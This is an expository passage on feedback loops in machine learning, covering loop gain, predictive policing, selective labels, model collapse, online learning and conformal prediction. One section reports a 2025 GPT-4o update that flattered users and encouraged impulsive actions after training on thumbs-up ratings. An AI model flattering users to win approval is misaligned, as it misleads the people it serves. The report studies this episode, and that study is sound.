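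Almost all of this work is theoretical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map, because to collect one, an institution would have to deploy many models and wait for people to react to each one. Most experiments instead take a real dataset, such as credit records, and assume how people would react. A few studies use real data on the simpler case in which predictions affect outcomes but not inputs. A lender can therefore look up what happens at ε = 0.5 and at ε = 1.2, but it has little evidence about which is closer to its own situation.

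## When does feedback amplify an error?

In the lending example with ε = 0.5, suppose a recession adds $1 of write-offs per $100 lent. The lender responds by charging more interest, which causes another 50 cents of write-offs. Those lead to a further 25 cents, and so on. The total is $1 + $0.50 + $0.25 + … = $2, so feedback doubles the effect of the recession.

The loop gain g is the fraction of a deviation that each round passes on to the next, which is 0.5 here. (The contraction factor in the retraining theorem is an upper limit on its size.) If the original cause persists and g is between 0 and 1, the total effect is

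1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

times the first effect. The table shows how a first effect of 1 grows.

| Loop gain g | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 26 | Grows without limit |

When the gain g is close to 1, a small mistake in estimating it greatly changes the estimate of the total effect. A gain of 0.9 multiplies the first effect by 10 and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by 20, yet two or three rounds of data barely distinguish the two gains.

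If the cause lasts only one round, the deviation dies out when the gain is below 1. With a gain of 0.5, a one-round recession would raise the lender's write-offs by $1, then 50 cents, then 25 cents. With a gain of exactly 1, write-offs would stay $1 higher in every later round.

People also use "amplification" for an effect that needs no feedback loop. Suppose 10% of the posts on a social network are angry, but its ranking system makes them 30% of the posts users see. The system triples their share in a single pass. If users keep posting as before and the company does not retrain the system on their reactions, the share users see stays at 30%.

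A loop arises if exposure changes what people write. Suppose each extra percentage point of angry posts in the feeds raises their share of new posts by 0.2 points. The ranking system turns one extra point among the posts into three points in the feeds, which then add 0.6 points to the next posts. The loop gain is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the long-run effect on the posts is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the initial effect. If users reacted only a tenth as strongly, the gain would be 0.06 and the loop would hardly matter, although the ranking system would still triple exposure.

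### Where police look for crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Some of the new records come from those patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe this loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. There are two areas, A and B, and one police officer. The urn holds a red ball for each crime record from A and a black ball for each one from B. Each day has three steps:

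1. The department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, the department adds a ball of the same colour.

The officer therefore visits each area in proportion to its share of the records, although the department wants visits in proportion to each area's share of crime.

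Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, but A has 60% of the records. The officer goes to A on 60% of days and, on average, finds 60% of the new crimes there, so the new records have the same split as the old ones. The same would happen with any other starting share, so the loop gain is 1 and nothing moves the patrols towards an even split.

In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the initial numbers of records in A and B. If each area starts with one record, every long-run share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If A starts with 600 records and B with 400, A's long-run share will be close to 60%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With more initial records, the allocation depends more on the department's history and less on chance, but the crime rates never influence it.

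Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. If both areas have equally many records, B accounts for 11/21 = 52.4% of the new ones, which is exactly its share of crime. But the department then sends more patrols to B, so B accounts for more than 52.4% of the next records. Whatever the current ratio of B's records to A's, the expected ratio among new records is 1.1 times as high. The gain is 1 and the difference in crime rates persists, so the deviation keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols end up in B with probability 1.

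That result describes the limit, which can be very far away. If both areas start with 100 records and we ignore chance, B's share of patrols reaches 60% after about 14,000 records and 90% only after about 3.5 trillion. Old records slow the process down. If the department used only the latest period's records, the ratio of B's patrols to A's would rise by 10% each period, and B would have about 90% of the patrols after 23 periods. Discarding old data therefore speeds up the feedback here, although it is often sensible when conditions change.

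Police also receive reports from residents of both areas, wherever the officer is. Suppose the department gives reports and discoveries equal weight, and residents report crime at its true rate. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, B then receives 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, compared with the correct 52.4%. The reports reduce the loop gain to about one third, because patrols produce only about a third of the records. That gain multiplies the initial deviation from an even split by 1.5, from 2.4 percentage points to 3.6.

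The remaining error can be large. If the department gives discoveries nine times the weight of reports, B receives 62.4% of the patrols. If the weights are equal but the crime rates are 10% and 20%, B receives 73.2% when it should receive 66.7%. Ensign and colleagues point out that the error is small when the areas have similar crime rates, but that predictive policing is useful only when the rates differ.

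They also ran simulations with police records from Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimates based on public health data put drug use in the first at only about 1.6 times the level in the second. By those estimates, 61% of patrols should go to the first area. The urn model sent all of them there when it used only incidents that patrols discovered. Adding residents' reports brought the share closer to 61%, but did not fully correct it.

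Ensign and colleagues then simulated PredPol, a commercial program, 300 times for one year each. Its patrol allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. The simulations start from real records, but the later crimes and patrols are artificial, so the results show how the software behaves under stated assumptions and do not establish what happened in Oakland.

The proposed correction changes the data and leaves the software alone. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department drops each crime that officers discover in A with a probability of 90%, and each one they discover in B with a probability of 10%. Per day, it then keeps on average

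- from A: 0.9 × (crime rate in A) × 0.1 records
- from B: 0.1 × (crime rate in B) × 0.9 records

The patrol shares have the same effect on both lines, so the ratio of new records equals the ratio of crime rates. The department should not thin out residents' reports, because those reports do not depend on where it sends officers. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn and the corrected PredPol both fluctuated around the correct shares, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

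Dropping records is wasteful, since with a 90–10 split and equal crime rates the department keeps only 18% of its discoveries. It could instead keep them all and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, which is the importance weighting described earlier. Both versions need some patrols in every area and assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that crime reporting differs by area and type of crime, and warn that their correction might then fail.

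### Outcomes that nobody sees

A police department that sends no officers to an area discovers no crime there. This problem, known as selective labels, also affects lenders and courts, and it makes some errors much more persistent than others.

Suppose a lender makes ten trial loans to each of 100 kinds of applicant, then keeps lending only to the kinds that repay at least eight. If every kind has a true repayment rate of 90%, about seven will fail the trial by bad luck. The lender then stops lending to them, so it never gets the data that would show its mistake.

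If the true rate were 60%, about 17 of the 100 kinds would pass the trial by luck. But the lender would keep lending to those applicants, see many of them default and correct its estimate. Retraining therefore corrects mistaken approvals but not mistaken rejections. The lender's records look steadily better because all the remaining errors concern applicants it no longer lends to.

Making a few deliberate exceptions to the model's decisions will help, but collecting more data of the same kind will not. A lender could approve a random 2% of the applicants whom its model rejects, and count each of them 50 times when it retrains. This would cause some extra defaults, and the large weights would make the estimates noisy. Random exceptions may be unacceptable in other fields, such as criminal justice, where a court would have to release dangerous defendants at random.

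### Models that label their own training data

A model's errors can also enter its own training data when its developer mistakes the model's labels for human ones. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of a program that tags photographs. Some users post pictures online with the program's tags. When the developer later collects tagged pictures from the internet to train the next version, some of the tags are the program's own. Google's researchers worried that their translation software might train on its own published translations, so they began to watermark its output.

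In Taori and Hashimoto's model, each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the current model. The developer then retrains on everything collected so far. The calibration error δ affects how far a statistic of the model's labels, such as the share of nurses, can drift from its value in human labels. Calibration error here means the largest expected gap between the statistic in the model's labels and the same statistic in the model's training data.

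Let g = k/(m + k) be the share of model labels among the new examples. The argument has three steps:

1. The first model trains on human labels only, so its own labels are off by at most δ.
2. At most a share g of the next training set comes from the model, so that training set is off by at most gδ. The next model adds its own calibration error, which makes δ + gδ.
3. Repeating this gives δ(1 + g + g² + …), which never exceeds δ/(1 − g).

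Since 1 − g = m/(m + k), the limit is

(m + k)/m × δ

The share of model labels thus acts as the loop gain. An initial error of one percentage point can grow to at most five points if people label 20% of the new examples and the model labels the rest, or to at most two if people label half. The proof assumes that the kinds of pictures people take do not change and that the calibration error does not increase as the dataset grows.

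Even with many human labels, the bound is useful only if δ is small, and δ depends on how the model chooses labels. For example, suppose two thirds of the women in a set of photographs of healthcare workers are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the most likely label will label them all as nurses, giving a calibration error of 33 points. If it labels 80% of new pictures and humans label the rest, the share of nurses among the new labels rises from 67% to 93%.

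A model that samples its answers would instead label a random two thirds of the pictures "nurse" and the rest "doctor". Its labels have the same proportions as the human ones, so retraining on them does not change those proportions, however many pictures it labels. But it mislabels 44% of these pictures, compared with 33% for the model that always answers "nurse". A developer who chooses the model with the higher test accuracy will therefore pick the one that always answers "nurse", which distorts its own future training data.

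Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop with real training in three settings.

| Task | Statistic | Start | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small images, half of them dogs | Share labelled "dog" | About 50% | 0.8 points higher after 90 rounds |
| Describing activities in photographs | Share labelled female, for activities with mostly female subjects | 70% in the data, 90% from the first model | 97% after 16 rounds |
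| Completing sentences by sampling | Quotation marks per text | 0.4 | 0.6 after 13 rounds |
| Completing sentences by searching for the likeliest text | Quotation marks per text | 2.5 | 5.7 after 13 rounds |

In all four rows, the model labelled 80% of the new examples. The image classifier was stable even though it always outputs the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with a conjecture from earlier research that classifiers that fit their training data perfectly behave as if they were sampling labels when inputs are ambiguous. The dog classifier became more accurate as its dataset grew, so its developer would have seen an improving model with a slowly growing bias.

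Most of the distortion in the photographs of activities arose before any feedback. The first model raised the female share by 20 points, and the feedback loop added only seven more, partly because the share cannot exceed 100%. Labels for activities with mostly male subjects became more male.

The number of quotation marks in the last row, which Taori and Hashimoto used as a sign of repetitive text, rose above their theoretical limit. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, but the theorem requires a bound that holds for every dataset in the loop. Deliberately overfitting the language model reduced the final count from 5.7 to 0.8, which is consistent with the conjecture about samplers. But it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, from 32 to 599, an increase few developers would accept.

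### Model collapse

If people stop adding examples, m is zero and the bound becomes infinite. Researchers have studied this case mainly for generative models, which produce text or images, and call the resulting decline "model collapse".

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare cases disappear first. If one text in a thousand mentions a rare disease and a model trains on a thousand texts, there is a 37% chance that none of those texts mentions it. That model then cannot learn about the disease, and neither can any later one. When each model is a normal distribution fitted to the previous model's output, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original data grows without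 limit.

The degradation in their experiment was milder than in the theorem. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the original model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. The models generated text by searching for likely sequences, the method that proved unstable in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, so sampling might have led to a smaller decline.

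In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that people do not discard the original data after training a model. They assumed instead that generated data accumulate alongside the original data. They used linear regression to compare replacing the data with accumulating them. Each generation fits a line (or its equivalent with many features) to labels with random noise.

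When each generation's labels replace the previous ones, each model inherits the whole error of its predecessor and adds a new error of the same size. The errors are independent, so the expected squared error after n generations is n times that of the first model. When data accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the dataset. Its noise therefore adds only 1/n² to the squared error, and the total stays below

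1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error. The table compares both cases with a developer who collects the same amount of real data as in the accumulating case.

| Generation | Generated data replace old data | Generated data accumulate | Only real data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, even though the share of real data falls towards zero. Whether the model still counts as collapsed depends on the baseline. After ten generations, it is 55% worse than the first model, which was trained only on real data, and about 15 times worse than a model trained on the same total amount of data, all of it real.

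The result also depends on the errors being random. Suppose each generation instead makes the same systematic error δ relative to its training data, as a model that favours "nurse" would. With no new human labels, the deviation after n generations is δ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). This is 2.9δ after ten generations and 5.2δ after a hundred. It grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit. Accumulating old data averages out noise but only slows the growth of a consistent bias. A steady supply of new human data would limit the bias, as in Taori and Hashimoto's bound.

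Experiments broadly agree with the regression results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained chains of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose over the generations when data were replaced, and stayed the same or fell when data accumulated. A model of drug molecules behaved similarly. But in a model of human faces, error kept rising with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite earlier work on a smaller dataset, where performance fell quickly despite accumulation.

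By 2025, the disagreement was partly about what "model collapse" meant. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that overlaps with Gerstgrasser's, reports eight definitions across 28 papers. Some papers mean any loss compared with real data, others an error that grows forever, and others the disappearance of rare cases. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

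Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely because developers keep their old data, add new data and filter both. Using the simplest model of repeated sampling, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models on today's quantity of text before noticing the onset of total collapse, in which only one kind of output is left. But rare cases vanish much earlier. The researchers expect such losses, though they cannot say how many or how fast, and note that the harm often falls on minority groups.

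*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method, avoids collapse on accumulated data under common assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. The number of samples needed in each generation grows only slowly with the number of generations. The paper also constructs cases outside those assumptions where the method works well on real data but collapses arbitrarily quickly on accumulated data. These cases are artificial, and no one has yet found conditions for avoiding collapse that are both necessary and sufficient.

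Other work is more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also states that a small proportion can be enough to cause collapse. These claims are compatible with the bounded error in the table, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. A company that expects each larger dataset to produce a better model would still consider that a serious failure. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse in this stricter way, as an error much higher than the same amount of natural data would give.

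Results also differ between types of model. In Shumailov's experiment, keeping 10% of the original articles was nearly enough to prevent degradation. Diffusion models generate data, often images, by gradually removing noise, and *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a case in which the generated distribution keeps spreading out when only 10% of each round's data is fresh.

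*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (October 2026) describes the literature as agreeing that retraining on generated data does not by itself determine whether training is stable. Stability also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data the developer keeps and how the training set grows. Developers would therefore benefit from knowing how much of a new dataset came from other models, but generated text on the internet is rarely labeled.

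### Evidence from systems in use

Researchers controlled every step of the feedback loop in the experiments with photographs and generated text, but companies that run large systems rarely publish data on more than one step.

Recommender systems learn from clicks on the items they recommend. An item that the system never recommends gets no clicks, so this is another case of selective labels. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, searched for studies that tried to reduce such biases and tested the result with retraining. Of 347 papers, 24 qualified, and 22 of those were about recommender systems. Slightly more than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as click rate, and not fairness.

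An earlier survey cited by Stoecker and colleagues found that 115 of 127 studies used fixed datasets without updating the model. Those studies can detect only bias that arises in one pass. This matters because, in simulations with many rounds of retraining, some corrections have worked at first and failed later. But simulated users react as the designers assume, as in the news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, so a simulation cannot be used to measure the loop gain of a real service.

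On a social network, a researcher can give a random group of users a chronological feed and compare it with the ranked feed that everyone else sees. The difference measures the one-pass effect, which is how much exposure the ranking adds. It does not measure the loop gain, because both groups read posts by the same people, most of whom see the ranked feed and write in response to it. To measure the loop gain, the researcher would have to change the ranking for whole communities that have little contact with each other, then follow what their members post.

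On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

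OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial had the same weakness as the training signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive numbers. It changed the model's instructions on the evening of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the old version the next day.

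OpenAI used ratings of earlier answers to help train the GPT-4o update, which then gave new answers, so part of a loop existed. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days and reports no measurements over repeated rounds. The episode therefore shows that one round of user feedback can change a model noticeably, but not how much a further round would have added. Even the effect of the ratings alone is uncertain, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

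A feedback loop can also pass through people who adopt a model's biases. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, describe hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which participants chose between candidates with help from a biased system. Participants followed the system's racial preferences almost exactly when the bias was moderate, and resisted only when it was extreme.

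Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that this creates a feedback loop in which biased decisions enter the data that train the next model, so bias grows from one generation to the next. The hiring experiments support only the link from model to person, because nobody retrained a model on the participants' choices. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite studies in which newer language models show stronger biases than older ones, but newer models also differ in size, data and training methods, so the increase need not come from feedback.

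The effect of the measured link depends on the strength of the unmeasured ones. Suppose people adopt 90% of a hiring model's bias, as measured in the experiment with participants. If employers use the model for half of their decisions, those decisions supply 20% of the next model's evidence, and nothing else in the loop strengthens the bias, the gain is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, and feedback increases the original bias by about 10%. With the same experimental result, if employers used the model for every decision and the next model learned only from those decisions, the gain would be 0.9 and the bias would grow tenfold unless it reached a limit first.

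## Can a learner succeed on data of any origin?

Most of the guarantees described so far assume something about where the data come from, for example that one rule labels both old and new applicants, or that people react smoothly to a new model. Online learning needs no such assumption. Cases arrive one at a time, the learner predicts each outcome before seeing it, and an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm may choose every case.

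No learner can guarantee few mistakes under these conditions, because the opponent could decide every outcome by tossing a coin. Guarantees therefore limit the learner's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best fixed rule in a comparison set.

### Multiplicative weights

Suppose a lender has 100 candidate scorecards and must decide on 10,000 applications in turn. Assume for now that it immediately learns whether each applicant would have repaid, even if it rejected them.

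A lender that always follows the scorecard with the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose it has two scorecards, one that approves everyone and one that rejects everyone. An opponent who can foresee the lender's decisions sends a defaulter whenever the lender will approve and a good borrower whenever it will reject. The lender is wrong every time, while one of the two scorecards is right at least half the time. The same thing happens to any lender whose decisions are predictable, so the lender has to choose at random.

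Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, name multiplicative weights as one of the standard methods with low regret. It works as follows:

1. Give each of the N rules a weight of 1.
2. For each case, pick a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.

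With η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret after T rounds is at most

√(T ln N / 2)

For 100 scorecards and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 152 more mistakes than the best scorecard makes, which adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error rate. If the best scorecard misjudges 20% of the applicants, the lender misjudges at most 21.5% on average, no matter who chose the applicants. Here η is 0.061, so each mistake reduces a scorecard's weight by about 6%.

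The proof tracks the total weight of all the rules. Let L be the lender's expected number of mistakes and L* the number made by the best rule.

1. If rules with a share q of the weight are wrong in some round, the lender errs with probability q, and the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − q + q·e^(−η). This factor is at most e^(−ηq + η²/8), so the total weight after T rounds is at most N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8).
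2. The best rule alone still has a weight of e^(−ηL*), so the total is at least that.
3. Comparing the two gives L − L* ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8. The chosen η makes the two terms equal, at about 76 mistakes each.

No step uses the probability of a case. The only randomness is in the lender's own choice, and the opponent must not know the result in advance.

A learner with low regret can still have a high error rate, particularly when conditions change. Suppose one scorecard errs on 5% of applicants in years of growth and 45% in a recession, while another always errs on 20%. If a recession begins halfway through, the second is the best fixed scorecard, and the lender is again guaranteed an error rate of at most 21.5%. Switching from the first scorecard to the second when the recession began would have given 12.5%. The lender can add such combinations to the comparison set. There are about 100 million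 ways to choose a first scorecard, a second one and a time to switch, but the regret bound depends on that number only through its logarithm, so it doubles to 3.0 points and the lender is guaranteed an error rate of at most 15.5%.

### Mistakes that an opponent can force

The bound does not cover infinite classes. When an opponent chooses the data, a finite VC dimension is no longer enough to make these classes learnable. Income thresholds, for example, have VC dimension 1 but cannot be learned in this setting.

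Suppose incomes lie between $0 and $100,000. The opponent first sends an applicant with an income of $50,000 and tosses a coin to decide whether this person repays. If the applicant repays, the threshold must be at or below $50,000, so the next applicant earns $25,000. If not, the next applicant earns $75,000. The opponent keeps choosing the middle of the remaining range. Because each outcome is a coin toss, the lender is wrong half the time, whatever it does. Yet some threshold is right about every applicant so far, so the regret grows by half a mistake per round.

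The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on every deterministic learner while some rule in the class is right about all the cases. It is infinite for income thresholds. Cohen and colleagues write that it determines which classes are learnable online, just as the VC dimension does for PAC learning. They also show that if applicants can game the model and each has at most k moves, the lowest number of mistakes the lender can guarantee grows by a factor of about log k when it sees the original features, and by a factor of up to about k when it sees only the altered ones.

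### When the opponent cannot place inputs exactly

After thirty rounds of this game, the remaining range of incomes is less than a hundredth of a cent wide. The attack works only if the opponent can place a case inside a range that narrow. Smoothed analysis assumes it cannot. The opponent still chooses the distribution each case is drawn from, but that distribution must be spread over a range of inputs, and chance decides the exact value.

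Suppose the opponent has to draw each income at random from a range at least $1,000 wide, with every value equally likely. The lender can then replace the infinitely many thresholds with 100,000 thresholds spaced $1 apart and run multiplicative weights on those. Its regret bound over 10,000 rounds is 240 mistakes.

The best threshold may lie between two of these, but its decisions differ from those of the next one up only for applicants in a gap of less than $1. Each applicant lands in a given gap with a probability of at most 0.1%, so each gap receives at most about ten applicants on average. With a probability above 99.9%, no gap receives more than 35. The lender's total regret is therefore at most about 275 mistakes, or 2.8 points per round, compared with 50 points against the exact opponent.

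Similar arguments work for other classes of finite VC dimension, because a finite set of representative rules can stand in for the whole class. Whether the assumption holds depends on who controls the input. It is plausible when the input is a measured quantity such as blood pressure, but doubtful when a fraudster can type any figure into a form.

### A promise about coverage

Another kind of online guarantee needs no comparison set. Suppose the lender predicts a range for each branch's monthly write-offs, such as $3 to $7 per $100 lent. Coverage is the share of these ranges that contain the actual outcome.

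Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the width of its prediction range. For 90% coverage, it makes the range wide enough to have contained 90% of past outcomes. If the data are i.i.d., the next outcome then falls inside the range about 90% of the time, however poor the underlying model is. In a recession, the errors grow and coverage falls.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by changing the width after every outcome. Let α be the share of outcomes that the lender is willing to miss. In round t, the range is wide enough to have contained a share 1 − α_t of past outcomes, and afterwards

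α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range. Each hit raises it by 0.05 points. The changes cancel when one range in ten misses.

For any sequence of outcomes, the share of misses over T rounds differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

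This is because α_t cannot move far below 0 or above 1. When it is below 0, the range includes every possible value, so there are no misses and α_t rises, and when it is above 1, the range is empty, so every outcome is a miss and α_t falls. The total change in α_t is γ times the difference between the allowed and the actual number of misses, so that difference is limited too. If α₁ is also 10%, the limit is 181 misses. That is 1.8 percentage points over 10,000 rounds, but 36 points over 500 rounds, which is too loose to be of much use.

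Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, measuring coverage over windows of 500 trading days. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a method with a fixed α_t clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage strayed from 90% no more than chance would explain, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted the 2020 presidential vote in about 3,000 American counties, ordered from east to west. Coverage dropped whenever the sequence reached a new time zone with the fixed method, but not with the adaptive one.

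### Where coverage can still be poor

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the i.i.d. one, since it covers only the average over the stream. The paper is right that the difference matters. A lender whose ranges contained every outcome for nine years and none in the tenth would have 90% coverage. The adaptive method would react sooner, but starting from an α_t of 10%, it takes 23 misses in a row before the range includes everything. With monthly predictions, that is almost two years.

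The way the lender measures errors also affects how much coverage swings. In the stock market test, coverage swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès used the absolute error instead of the error relative to the prediction, because absolute errors are far larger in turbulent times.

The promise does not require the ranges to be informative either. A method could ignore the data, give an unlimited range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time, and have exactly 90% coverage.

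Overall coverage can be high while coverage for one group is low. If 10% of borrowers are self-employed, coverage of 95% for salaried borrowers and 45% for self-employed ones averages 90%. Ramalingam and colleagues extend the method to groups that the lender names in advance, which may overlap. Each group has its own adjustment, and a borrower's range depends on the sum of the adjustments for all the borrower's groups. After a miss, all the adjustments in that sum increase. The proven bound on the error in a group's coverage is proportional to √T divided by the group's size, so it takes longest to tighten for small groups. In their experiments, the adjustments stayed much smaller than the theorem allows.

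They also show that low regret does not by itself ensure coverage. Suppose the lender wants 50% coverage, and the width it needs alternates between 0.5 and 1. A learner that alternates between 0.4 and 0.9 is always 0.1 too narrow, so it never covers the outcome. But any fixed width is off by at least 0.25 on average, so the learner has no regret under the usual loss for this problem. A stricter measure, swap regret, compares each width the learner has used with the best alternative for those same rounds. This learner has swap regret because 0.5 would have been better every time it chose 0.4. Under mild conditions, low swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage among the rounds in which the learner used the same width.

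Work from 2026 has examined the drawbacks of the long-run guarantee. If each of a lender's ranges had exactly a 10% chance of missing, the number of misses over a million rounds would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 300, so it would be more than 181 away from 100,000 about 55% of the time. The adaptive method with the settings above always keeps the number within 181 of 100,000. To do this, it widens its ranges after an unlucky run, even if nothing about the data has changed.

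*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows exactly when enforcing coverage on every sequence worsens performance on i.i.d. data. Suppose the share of misses must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of its target on every sequence. If β is at most ½, an algorithm can meet this requirement and still match ordinary conformal prediction on i.i.d. data, up to a constant factor. It uses the ordinary method and overrides it only when the limit is about to be broken. If β is larger, the limit is tighter than the chance variation in the share of misses, so the algorithm must keep departing from the correct range. The adaptive method with a constant step has β = 1, the strictest case.

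A lender may still need a strict limit that holds at all times. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that a long-run guarantee can permit a miss before anyone has the resources to correct it, and examines how much larger the prediction sets must be to rule this out.

### Calibration on the data a model causes

The 1954 argument showed that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions are continuous, but it did not show how to find one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses online learning to find forecasts that are correct on average, even when reactions are not continuous.

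In his setting, predictions may affect outcomes but not features. A person's features x come from a fixed distribution, the model f outputs a prediction p between 0 and 1, and the outcome y may depend on x and p in any way. This covers a lender whose interest rates affect repayment, but not applicants who alter their forms.

A model is calibrated if its predictions match the observed frequencies, and multicalibrated if they also match within many subsets of cases. Perdomo describes the subsets by a collection C of test functions c(x, p) and calls a model performatively multicalibrated, with error ε, if

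|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C

where E is the average over the data that the model itself produces. With c = 1, the test checks whether the average prediction equals the average outcome. If c is 1 for self-employed applicants and 0 for everyone else, it checks this for the self-employed. Tests that depend on p check whether high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

Several online algorithms keep the total of c(x, p)(y − p) small for every test, on any sequence. The simplest case has only the test c = 1. The algorithm keeps a running total of outcomes minus predictions, and predicts 1 if the total is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. The total cannot rise after a prediction of 1 or fall after a prediction of 0, so it never exceeds 1 in size, even if someone chooses each outcome after seeing the prediction. More tests matter because a forecaster that only predicts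 0 or 1 can be right on average without being informative. To handle them, the algorithm looks for a prediction at which the past errors on similar cases cancel out.

Perdomo's first theorem turns such an algorithm into a single model. The lender runs the algorithm for n rounds on real applicants and keeps the n prediction rules that it used along the way. For each later applicant, it picks one of these rules at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting model passes every test with an error of at most

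Regret(n)/n + 4√((ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/n)

where |C| is the number of tests and Regret(n) is the online algorithm's bound on its total error for any test.

As with the stable mixtures of Farina and Perdomo, each rule produces the same distribution in the final model as it did in its own round. The final model's expected error is therefore the average of the expected errors over the n rounds. The online guarantee limits the errors that actually occurred. A standard inequality for random sequences limits how far these differ from the expected errors, which gives the second term. The proof does not require comparing the outcomes of two different predictions, so it holds even if people's reactions jump at a cutoff.

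For one algorithm that Perdomo analyses, Regret(n) is √(n|C|), provided that each test is continuous in p. With ten tests, 100,000 applicants and δ = 5%, the error is at most 3.9 percentage points. The formula multiplies a group's error by its share of applicants, so the bound is looser for small groups. In a group that makes up 10% of applicants, the average prediction could be off by 39 points. Reducing that bound to 3.9 points would take ten million applicants.

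The model has to choose at random because there may be no single correct forecast. In the earlier election example, the candidate gets 40% of the vote after any forecast of at least 50% and 60% after any lower one. A forecaster who announces 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half is right on average, since the forecasts and the results both average about 50%, but each forecast is wrong by about ten points. A test that is continuous in p cannot detect these errors because it treats 49.9% and 50% almost alike.

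Multicalibration also makes a model performatively stable under squared error. Let h be any alternative model. On the data that f produces,

(y − h)² = (y − p)² + 2(y − p)(p − h) + (p − h)²

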